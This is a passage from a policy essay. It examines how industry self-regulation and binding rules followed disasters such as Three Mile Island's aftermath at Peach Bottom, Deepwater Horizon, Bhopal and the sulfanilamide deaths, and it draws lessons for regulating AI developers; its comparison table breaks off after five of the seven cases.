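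INPO did not have this standing at first. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, recalled in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives carried out a review and gave it more authority. They could easily have weakened it instead, since it criticised their own companies. Presumably most of them were more worried about the worst plants than about their own inspections.

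According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO told the oil spill commission that in its first 15 years it had persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they fixed safety problems. INPO did this in private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is an exception because many of the letters became public.

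### The test at Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom and told the chief executive of its owner, Philadelphia Electric Company. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He wrote again because managers had reacted defensively to the findings, and in April 1986 he met the chief executive privately. INPO inspected again that October and raised the grade to 4.

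The oil spill commission's report states that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for about fifteen months after it received one. The plant's insurer, NEIL, presumably knew about the grade, because the plant's owner had agreed in 1984 to let INPO send its reports to NEIL. The NRC also left the plant running, although one of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985 and the agency proposed a fine in June 1986 after licensed operators made several errors.

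The NRC finally closed the plant after a tip-off. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's managers, and when that failed they went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the shutdown on 31 March. Operators had been sleeping in the control room, and witnesses also told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights there. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order, but neither Pate nor the NRC described it that way.

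INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the improvements were unlikely to last because the company's management had not fundamentally changed.

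In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. The company's chief operating officer told a member of the panel that the meeting had gone about as expected. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

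On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and complained that the company had punished people at the plant but seemed to have held nobody at headquarters responsible. He asked for copies to go to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC, all of whom could put pressure on the company. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA, a watchdog group. The chief executive retired in April. Zech (1988) told the Senate that the company said its revised plan included two of Pate's three recommendations, one of which was about holding people accountable.

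The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that August, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The NRC approved the restart in April 1989.

Pate's letter probably did cost the two executives their jobs. But by then the NRC had kept the plant shut for nine months, and the company was spending an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity and could not restart without the NRC's approval. INPO had been warning the same executives since the end of 1984 and had given the plant its lowest grade, which the insurer knew, but this had achieved little. Philadelphia Electric apparently didn't care enough about its peers' opinion for peer pressure to work. The case is better evidence for a private body with a regulator behind it than for a private body alone.

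### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants ran much better by about 2010 than in the 1980s. In Wallace's comparison of the two periods, which INPO itself also made, a typical plant went from producing 63% of its maximum output to 91%, and from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Walker also found consistent improvement across the industry from the mid-1980s.

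These are mostly measures of reliability, which owners had commercial reasons to improve even without INPO, since a plant loses money when it shuts down unexpectedly. They are probably related to safety too, because operators have fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake when a plant malfunctions less often. But they do not directly measure the risk of a meltdown.

No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, which is encouraging but only moderately strong evidence that the risk fell. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years of operation before the accident (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). There were nearly 3,000 more by 2010, on a rough count. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same and exactly one such accident was going to happen, the chance of it happening in the first 400 reactor-years would have been about one in eight. The risk probably fell,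 but luck is also a plausible explanation.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the NRC's, because both started to press the utilities harder at about the same time. The NRC's new, enforceable requirements for training, instruments and inspection covered some of the same weaknesses. The National Academies' panel knew of no study of whether detailed rules or self-regulation made nuclear plants safer, and suggested comparing cases where the NRC had issued rules with cases where it had left matters to the industry. INPO's peer inspections probably helped by spreading good practice between companies, which the NRC was not set up to do, but how much they helped is very uncertain.

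INPO's secrecy prevents the public from telling whether it is lenient. Only chief executives and site managers see a plant's assessment, and INPO removes the plant's name when it circulates lessons from an inspection. This secrecy also makes managers more likely to be frank with inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Even the state government had trouble getting information about Peach Bottom. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the two sides did not reach an agreement until February 1989.

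The nuclear industry was also unusually easy to organise. It had 54 utilities in 1988 and 26 by 2010, few enough for every chief executive to sit in one room. Ellis pointed out that they mostly served different regions and so competed little, used essentially the same technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. None of them could move a plant abroad or run one without a licence. Ellis also asked why other industries can't replicate INPO, and the weaker version that oil companies set up after Deepwater Horizon suggests that it is hard to do.

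Developers of open-weight models lack most of these features. They compete with one another across borders, guard their training methods and need no American licence to publish. INPO could also return to a bad plant year after year, and at Peach Bottom the NRC could keep the reactors shut until the owner changed its management. A critical review of a model would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

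## Why did Deepwater Horizon produce a weaker industry body?

About six months after the blowout of 20 April 2010, the federal government required offshore oil companies to adopt a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), a written programme for finding and controlling hazards. The industry's trade association had previously only recommended such programmes. In 2011 the industry also founded the Center for Offshore Safety, which shares safety data and accredits the auditors who check these programmes. The government can penalise a company that breaks the SEMS rule, but the Center has far less power than INPO, and a company can stay out of it and keep drilling.

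### A recommended practice becomes law

BP was drilling the Macondo well from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. Cement that another contractor, Halliburton, pumped to the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas. Rig staff misread a pressure test that showed the leak, according to the investigation summarised in the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023). The blowout preventer, the emergency device for closing the well, then failed to seal it. Nine of the eleven people who died worked for Transocean.

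Investigators of the 2003 blackout could point to standards that power companies had broken, but at Macondo some of the most important standards did not exist. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report, the national commission on the spill noted that federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement. The rules did not cover the misread pressure test either. The regulator had taken many of its rules from standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main standard-setter and also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning something almost every operator could already meet.

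API had published its recommended practice on safety management, RP 75, in 1993. The Minerals Management Service, then the offshore regulator, spent years trying to make safety management systems compulsory, and API opposed the effort throughout the 2000s. Many of the companies affected already worked under similar rules in the North Sea and Canada. Britain had introduced its rules after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

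The Interior Department announced a mandatory rule in September 2010 and adopted it in October. Like the NRC after Three Mile Island, Interior could move quickly because it already regulated the industry. A suitable text was also available, and Interior's staff had wanted the rule for years. API had held the rule off for most of a decade, so the blowout probably led to its adoption.

Putting RP 75 into a regulation also had a drawback, because the regulation refers to a particular edition and does not change when API revises the document. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) reports that the regulation still referred to the third edition in 2023, although API had published a fourth in 2019. The third edition says only that companies "may" consider human factors, meaning how well equipment and procedures suit the people who use them.

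### What SEMS requires and who checks it

SEMS requires a company to have a programme for managing safety, but doesn't prescribe how to drill a well. Under the eCFR's *What must I include in my SEMS program?*, the company must document the programme and show it on request to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which has regulated offshore safety since October 2011. The company has to analyse hazards, write operating procedures, keep equipment in working order and control changes to its plans. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the auditing requirements for my SEMS program?* (2014) also requires it to investigate incidents and look for common root causes. In April 2013 BSEE added further elements, including workers' authority to stop dangerous work.

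The 2013 rule also changed who does the audits by requiring an accredited outside firm to lead each one. The team leader can have no affiliation with the company, but other members may be company staff. Audits run on a three-year cycle and must include at least 15% of a company's production and well operations, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). A company can therefore leave most of its operations out of each cycle. After an audit, the company sends the auditor's report to BSEE and draws up a plan with a schedule for correcting any deficiencies, which BSEE can require it to fix.

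In 2012, a National Academies committee advised BSEE to rely on trained auditors who worked for the company but not at the site under audit, because companies would be more likely to accept their findings. BSEE chose outside auditors instead, presumably because it thought the public would trust them more. Both arguments are reasonable, and the present rule is a compromise, since company employees can still join the audit team.

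More seriously, SEMS applies only to operators, the companies that hold the leases, while contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore. In December 2016 a federal court in Louisiana held that BSEE could not impose civil penalties on contractors. An operator has to check that its contractors' workers can do their jobs safely, but the contractors need not have a SEMS. If the Macondo accident happened again, the rule would bind BP but not Transocean or Halliburton, which shared responsibility for the errors. North Sea regulators can regulate contractors directly.

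SEMS looks more like the new state AI laws than like the grid's standards. Each oil company writes its own programme and an outside auditor checks whether the company followed it, much as Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028. But unlike an American AI developer, an oil company also needs BSEE to approve its drilling plan and issue a permit before it starts.

The commission wanted Interior to go further and adopt something like Britain's "safety case", in which the company responsible for an installation must explain in detail how it will control the risk of a major accident at that site. The company has to reduce the risk until any further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator must accept the document before work begins. A review can take a dozen or more specialists several months, and later inspections last several days, while BSEE's inspections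 usually take a few hours or a day.

Interior chose SEMS instead. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, argued in 2016 that companies could satisfy SEMS by completing a list of activities without reducing the risk much. A National Academies committee was less critical. It thought that BSEE's approvals, taken together, examined equipment about as closely as a safety case does, but didn't examine management as closely.

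The committee also pointed out that American regulators had used a similar process for deepwater production since 1995. By 2013 they had approved 1,271 plans covering 410 projects, with one death and no significant spill. Those plans covered the design and operation of production systems, which is presumably why the record excludes Macondo, an exploration well. The companies that produce oil in deep water are also mostly large and experienced, so the approval process does not deserve all the credit.

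### The commission's case for an INPO for oil

The commission thought government regulation would never be enough, mainly because regulators could not match the industry's salaries or its range of expertise. It therefore urged oil companies to set up a safety institute modelled on INPO. Companies would share what the institute's inspectors learned, and might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.

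The presidential commission on the spill argued that oil companies had the same motive as nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. One company's accident had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the government had stopped deepwater drilling by companies that had nothing to do with it. There was also some evidence that better practice was possible. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

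The commission thought API, an obvious host for the institute, was unsuitable. API had lobbied against SEMS and against a stronger rule on reporting incidents, and it generally resisted rules that might raise its members' costs. It also worked by consensus, which the commission thought left it badly placed to push its slowest members. The commission doubted that the public would believe in reform led by a lobbying organisation.

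The commission recognised that INPO would be hard to copy:

- Drilling rigs move between sites and their technology keeps changing.
- The oil industry includes global companies, small independents and specialist contractors, which have little in common.
- Companies compete for oil, so they might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology. Some also feared that cooperation on safety could lead to antitrust claims.
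- There were many more offshore operations to inspect than nuclear sites, although the number of exploratory rigs was similar.

The government had one strong means of overcoming these problems, because it manages offshore oil on the public's behalf and sets the terms for drilling. The commission recommended that operators taking on new or transferred leases be required to join the safety institute or agree to audits. Audits became compulsory for operators, but membership did not.

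The oil spill commission arguably trusted self-regulation too much, and some of the best evidence for this is in its own report. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman abandoned as "fundamentally flawed" four years later. The Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating coal ash after electric utilities opposed the regulation and offered a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil spill commission also suggested API's RP 75 as a starting point for the institute's standards, a few pages after criticising how API wrote standards.

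In its defence, the commission never proposed self-regulation alone. It argued that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and asked for an independent safety agency with enforcement powers. I think this answers the objection to the design of its proposal, but not the objection that it was too optimistic. The commission hoped that self-interest would lead oil companies to build a strong, independent institute, but the one they built was weaker than that.

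### What the Center can do to a company that fails

The industry put the Center for Offshore Safety inside its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API). The Center's clearest legal power is over auditors. The federal regulator, BSEE, approved it as the first body that could accredit the firms that lead audits of safety and environmental management systems (SEMS), and at that time it was the only one, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. The audits must also meet criteria that the Center published, or equivalent ones, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the auditing requirements for my SEMS program?*.

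This gives the Center no authority over the companies that the auditors examine. If an audit goes badly, BSEE receives the report and decides what to do. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, defines an accreditation body as an organisation that assesses and accredits auditors. It gives such a body no role in fining a company or closing a well. The Center could presumably expel a member, but this would do the company little harm, because it could keep drilling and using the Center's guidance and reports, which are available to every company offshore.

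Peer pressure is also weak. The Center's members accounted for about 60% or two-thirds of offshore production in 2023, depending on which of the National Academies' estimates is used. The committee found that the Center did not bring the industry's top executives together to lead or put pressure on one another, as INPO does. The Center had been cutting its once significant membership fee to a nominal amount, which attracted smaller companies. Having more members helps spread advice, but a body that has to work to attract members is unlikely to be strict with them.

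Putting the Center inside API probably did some harm, though perhaps less than the commission feared. The National Academies pointed out that the Center belongs to API's technical side, which is separate from its lobbyists, and that sharing API's administration saves money for safety work. I doubt moving it out would have changed much by itself. An independent Center with voluntary membership and no influence over permits, leases or insurance would still have had little means of pressuring companies.

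The oil industry could organise when it had a stronger reason to. In July 2010, three months after the blowout, four of the largest oil companies committed $1 billion to the Marine Well Containment Company, which would keep equipment ready to cap a runaway well. Independent producers worried about the cost, and many turned to a cheaper scheme. BSEE now accepts membership of either organisation as evidence of the response capability required for a drilling permit. This looks like the nuclear insurer's requirement that utilities join INPO, because a company that refuses to join must find another way to satisfy the regulator or insurer it depends on. But it is also much easier for companies to pay for shared equipment than to let competitors judge their management, so the permit requirement is probably only part of the reason they joined.

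Oil companies also had weaker financial ties to one another than reactor owners did, and the commission mentioned mutual insurance funds only as a proposal. The law capped an offshore company's liability for spill damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a regulation. Members of Congress proposed raising the cap to as much as $10 billion. Small producers feared they could not afford the insurance, and Congress had not acted by the end of 2010.

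The National Academies thought that worries about liability also apparently prevented the kind of sharing and leadership seen in aviation and nuclear power. Nuclear operators report their failings to INPO privately, whereas an oil company has to worry that a candid report might be used against it in court.

### Has offshore drilling become safer?

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), which covers the Gulf of Mexico, is the most thorough assessment of the reforms. It concluded that the management of major risks had improved considerably. The committee rated 15 elements of risk management, such as regulation, equipment design and safety culture, on a five-level scale, and found that most of the industry was approaching the middle level on most of them. It credited SEMS, tighter well-control rules, and better training and data for the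 improvement, among other things.

These ratings are the judgements of experienced people. The committee wanted to estimate the risk quantitatively but found that the data did not allow it. Some of the figures it did have were discouraging:

| Measure | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Loss of well control, per hour worked | Fell to zero between 2013 and 2017, then rose by 2021 to almost twice the 2013 rate |
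| Deaths | One a year from 2014 to 2018, six in both 2019 and 2020, two in 2021 |
| Fires | No clear improvement from 2010 to 2021 |
| Failures of safety valves and similar equipment | Companies apparently failed to report about 35% in 2019 and 41% in 2020 |

None of these is a good measure of the chance of another blowout like Macondo. The rate of lost well control was based on only four incidents in 2021 and nine in 2013, so a few events can change it a lot. Deaths at work often have causes unrelated to blowouts, and two of the deaths counted in 2020 were not occupational. BSEE attributed part of the rise in fires after 2017 to small kitchen and welding fires, and to a broader definition of a reportable fire.

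There has been no comparable blowout since 2010, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* notes. But the offshore industry also went about 20 years without a disaster on that scale under the old rules, from 1989 to 2009. Companies have also removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water for economic reasons, which reduced injuries and small spills.

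The audits give more direct evidence about SEMS. BSEE's 2020 review of the first three cycles found that deepwater operators averaged 5 deficiencies, against 11 for operators in shallower water. About half of all deficiencies arose because companies had not fully or consistently followed their own written policies. Auditors therefore found gaps between policy and practice, but companies' correction plans do not have to address root causes, and only 5 to 20% of the remedies tried to identify them, depending on the part of SEMS. BSEE still saw large differences in how well companies ran their systems.

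The committee found little sign of the cultural change the commission had wanted. Individual companies were working on it, but the committee saw no effort led by the industry as a whole. It also found that Congress had not strengthened protection for whistleblowers, and that few offshore workers reported incidents directly to the confidential national database.

### Rules that loosened

BSEE issued two large technical rules in 2016, six years after the blowout. One covered well control during drilling and set requirements for blowout preventers and a minimum safety margin for the pressure in a well. The other covered production safety equipment and required an independent party to verify that it could handle the most extreme conditions it might face.

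BSEE relaxed both within three years. In 2018 it dropped the independent verification for extreme conditions and cut back some visual inspections, citing better testing technology. In 2019 it let companies ask for exemptions from the fixed drilling margin and from some requirements to monitor wells remotely in real time. The industry had proposed such changes, arguing that a single margin did not suit every well. The National Academies thought, perhaps rightly, that the 2019 revision left the important reforms in place. But the 2018 change removed an outside check, which is harder to explain as a technical adjustment. In 2022 BSEE proposed further revisions to the well control rule, including one that would make companies report equipment failures directly to the agency instead of through the confidential database.

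SEMS lasted better. The section that lists what a programme must contain stayed unamended from April 2013 until 10 June 2026, according to the eCFR. SEMS may have survived because it leaves companies a good deal of freedom, so they had less reason to fight it. But it is still a regulation, like the 2016 rules, so Interior can weaken it without a new law, just as it made SEMS compulsory without one.

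## When does a disaster lead to binding rules, and when does it not?

The blackout, Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon cannot show how often disasters lead to binding rules, because people study them largely because of what changed afterwards. Even if every major safety law had followed a disaster, most disasters might still have led to no law. To estimate the odds, one would have to list disasters, including obscure ones, and count how many led to rules.

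The 2003 blackout led to legally enforceable standards for the power industry, but none of the three earlier rounds of large blackouts did. Someone who studied only 2003 would therefore overestimate how often blackouts lead to binding rules.

The nearest thing to a proper count covers natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) followed 85 countries over eight years to test whether those that suffered more disasters, or worse ones, went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. It measured severity by deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. After allowing for income, the type of hazard and the quality of each country's initial policies, it generally found no association.

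This result may not carry over to industrial accidents, because an earthquake has no manufacturer for a government to regulate. An average over 85 countries could also hide a few disasters that changed a great deal. Still, it is a reason to expect less change from the next disaster than the famous cases suggest.

### Focusing events

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon thought policy changes when officials are paying attention to a problem, specialists have a solution ready and the political mood is favourable. Most problems need a push to get noticed, and a disaster can provide it. The 2003 blackout fits this account well, because the industry had agreed on a solution in 1999.

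Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event more narrowly than Kingdon does. It must be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. DeLeo and colleagues point out that Covid-19 did not meet this definition, since it spread over months and across the whole world. They still found that it had a profound effect on what Congress and the media discussed, so slow harms can get attention too.

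Public attention to a disaster often does not lead to new rules. School shootings get a great deal of attention in the United States but seldom change the law, partly because each side in a bitter dispute floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single event is usually not enough, and that change comes after a community has experienced the same problem repeatedly. But the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster, since many such laws only put more money into existing programmes.

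The theory is better at explaining why a past disaster mattered than at predicting whether a future one will. It is also mainly about attention, so it doesn't help much in predicting whether the resulting rule will have any force. Four more American cases help show when a disaster matters and when the rule that follows has force.

### Sulfanilamide, 1937

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, and no law required a safety test. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), 105 patients died.

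The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. It had a legal basis for recalling Massengill's product only because the company had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search and, with local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

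President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The sequence fits what Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. They treat it as a common explanation among scholars of regulation. The narrative competes with the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries get the regulation that suits them.

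The poisonings may have hastened a law that was coming anyway. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, describes a five-year campaign that began when Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version of the bill in June 1933. Cavers, who had helped to draft it and called himself "a biased judge", thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. He thought opponents mostly tried to weaken the bill because defeating it outright would have lost them their customers' goodwill. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. The House passed one in 1936, but the bill then failed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertising.

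The deaths changed the law's content more clearly. None of the bills pending in 1937 would have required a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Cavers thought the disaster might have happened even if one of them had already passed. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short bill that barred new drugs from interstate commerce unless the government had found them not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a similar clause from the House went into the main bill. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a release standard, because products had to meet a condition before sale.

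The disaster seems to have removed resistance only to the clause of the bill that addressed it directly. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress gave the FTC control over drug advertising, with weaker penalties than the FDA's supporters wanted. Apple growers, who objected to limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block the government's regulations. The Secretary of Agriculture replied that it would be better to keep the old law.

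It is also unclear whether public outcry got the bill passed. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir, but Cavers says the bill never attracted wide public attention. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers blamed the press, which feared losing advertising, and Roosevelt, who gave the bill a low priority. Congress did notice the deaths, and both houses asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on them. A disaster can perhaps change a law by persuading a few legislators, without much public pressure.

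Ballentine found the same pattern in the events of 1962, when Congress passed a pending bill to strengthen drug regulation after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, so a disaster abroad can be enough to make Congress act.

### Bhopal, 1984

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service, although Union Carbide blamed a saboteur. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash argues that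 trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to have in place but not what they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could presumably comply with a small reduction in any kind of waste.

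Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider checked it. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

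Bhopal contributed to binding rules as well as to Responsible Care. In October 1986, 22 months after the leak, Congress required companies to report their toxic emissions and to help local authorities plan for chemical emergencies. In 1990 it ordered rules to prevent chemical accidents, which federal agencies issued in 1992 and 1996. An explosion that killed 23 people at a plant in Pasadena, Texas, in October 1989 also contributed to those later rules.

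### Did a code without penalties work?

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, using the emissions reports that Congress had required in 1986. Their sample ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members of the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and ran about a third of the facilities.

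A simple comparison of emissions would have been unfair to big plants and to those making inherently dirty products, so King and Lenox built a measure in several steps:

- They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that has to be reported to the government. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of the first kind counted 5,000 times as much.
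- For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and its predicted emissions.
- They averaged these scores for each company, giving more weight to larger facilities, and calculated how much the company improved from one year to the next.
- They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members, allowing for size, starting emissions, the dirtiness of their branch, how much of their business was in chemicals and how well known they were.

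The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about the same rate. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members in 1990, which suggests that some joined for protection from criticism.

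King and Lenox's study found no sign that Responsible Care had a benefit, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That was not a strong test, because it could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They also suggested that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. The study measured routine pollution, not accidents like Bhopal, which are too rare to measure in the same way. Responsible Care might therefore have made accidents less likely without this showing in the data.

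King and Lenox thought the problem was that chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect through public relations without reducing any pollution. Fishermen who overfish, by contrast, lose their fish. King and Lenox also contrasted the chemical industry with INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate. Rees, who had studied INPO, called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on. King and Lenox therefore suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. Peach Bottom supports their view, since INPO's warnings achieved little there until the regulator closed the plant.

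*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care, and *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discussed free riding as a more general weakness of self-regulation. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, which the trade magazine Chemical Processing called "remarkable". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, the 1986 reporting law was useful even though it set no limit on emissions, because without it nobody could have shown that the voluntary programme wasn't working. The American state laws that require AI developers to publish their risk assessments might be useful in the same way,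 if the reports contain enough detail to compare companies.

### Chemical plants after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made people worry that terrorists would turn chemical plants into weapons. Within two months, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill to make the plants more secure, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The industry opposed the bill, particularly the parts that would have pressed companies to switch to safer chemicals or processes, and the full Senate never voted on it.

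Congress finally acted in October 2006, in a short section of an annual spending law, and the Department of Homeland Security issued its rules the following April. Companies with high-risk plants had to assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan for approval, but the law barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. The authority was also temporary, though Congress extended it many times. By July 2023 the chemical industry supported the programme and the House had passed another extension almost unanimously, but one senator blocked a quick vote on it and the programme lapsed.

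Aviation changed much faster after the same attacks. Congress passed an aviation security law within ten weeks, and DeLeo and colleagues credit the attacks with significant changes to aviation security worldwide. The attackers had used airliners, and the government already regulated airlines and airports closely. Nobody had attacked a chemical plant, so the danger there was still a prediction. Attacks that kill many people create political pressure to "do something" (Birkland 2009), and after 11 September Congress could satisfy that pressure without dealing with chemical plants.

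### Equifax, 2017

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which collect people's financial histories and sell them to lenders. In 2017 hackers stole personal data it held on about 147 million people. They got in through a flaw in widely used web software. A fix had been available for about two months, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

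The FTC accused Equifax of breaking a federal rule that already required financial companies to protect customers' data, but the agency could not fine a company for a first violation. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states. The settlement, which applied only to Equifax, also required the company to let an outside assessor examine its security every two years. In 2018 Congress made credit freezes free, but it did not pass a general data-security law.

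Members of Congress had been proposing data-security bills since at least 2005, but they disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The breach did not settle either question, much as the sulfanilamide deaths did not settle the dispute over advertising. The victims also had little power as consumers, because lenders are the bureaus' main customers and people cannot easily keep their data out of the files. Despite its size, the breach was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition, because the harm was spread thinly over 147 million people, many of whom never noticed it.

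### The seven cases compared

The table lists the cases by date. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially those on shared fate. Times are in months from the disaster or the first reports of it.

| Case | Remedy already drafted? | Body already in place? | Known rules broken? | Shared fate? | Government's existing leverage | What became binding | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
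| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Mostly, but not the clause on new drugs | Yes, the FDA | No, except on labelling | Moderate | Seizure of mislabelled drugs | Proof of safety before sale | 8 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Regulator yes, industry body no | Mostly no | Strong | Plant licences | Stricter licensing rules; INPO in practice | 9 for INPO, 17 for emergency planning |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Partly, in some states' disclosure laws | Regulators and a trade association | Disputed | Strong, mainly reputation | Little over accident prevention | Emissions reports, later accident rules; Responsible Care had no penalties | 22 for reports, 58 for Responsible Care |
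| Chemical plants after 11 September 2001 | No | No | No | Weak | Almost none over security | Security plans, until 2023 | 61 for the law, 67 for the rules |
| Blackout, 2003 | Yes, with industry support | Yes, NERC | Yes | Strong, through the shared grid | Little over reliability | Technical standards with fines | 24 for the law, 46 for the standards |
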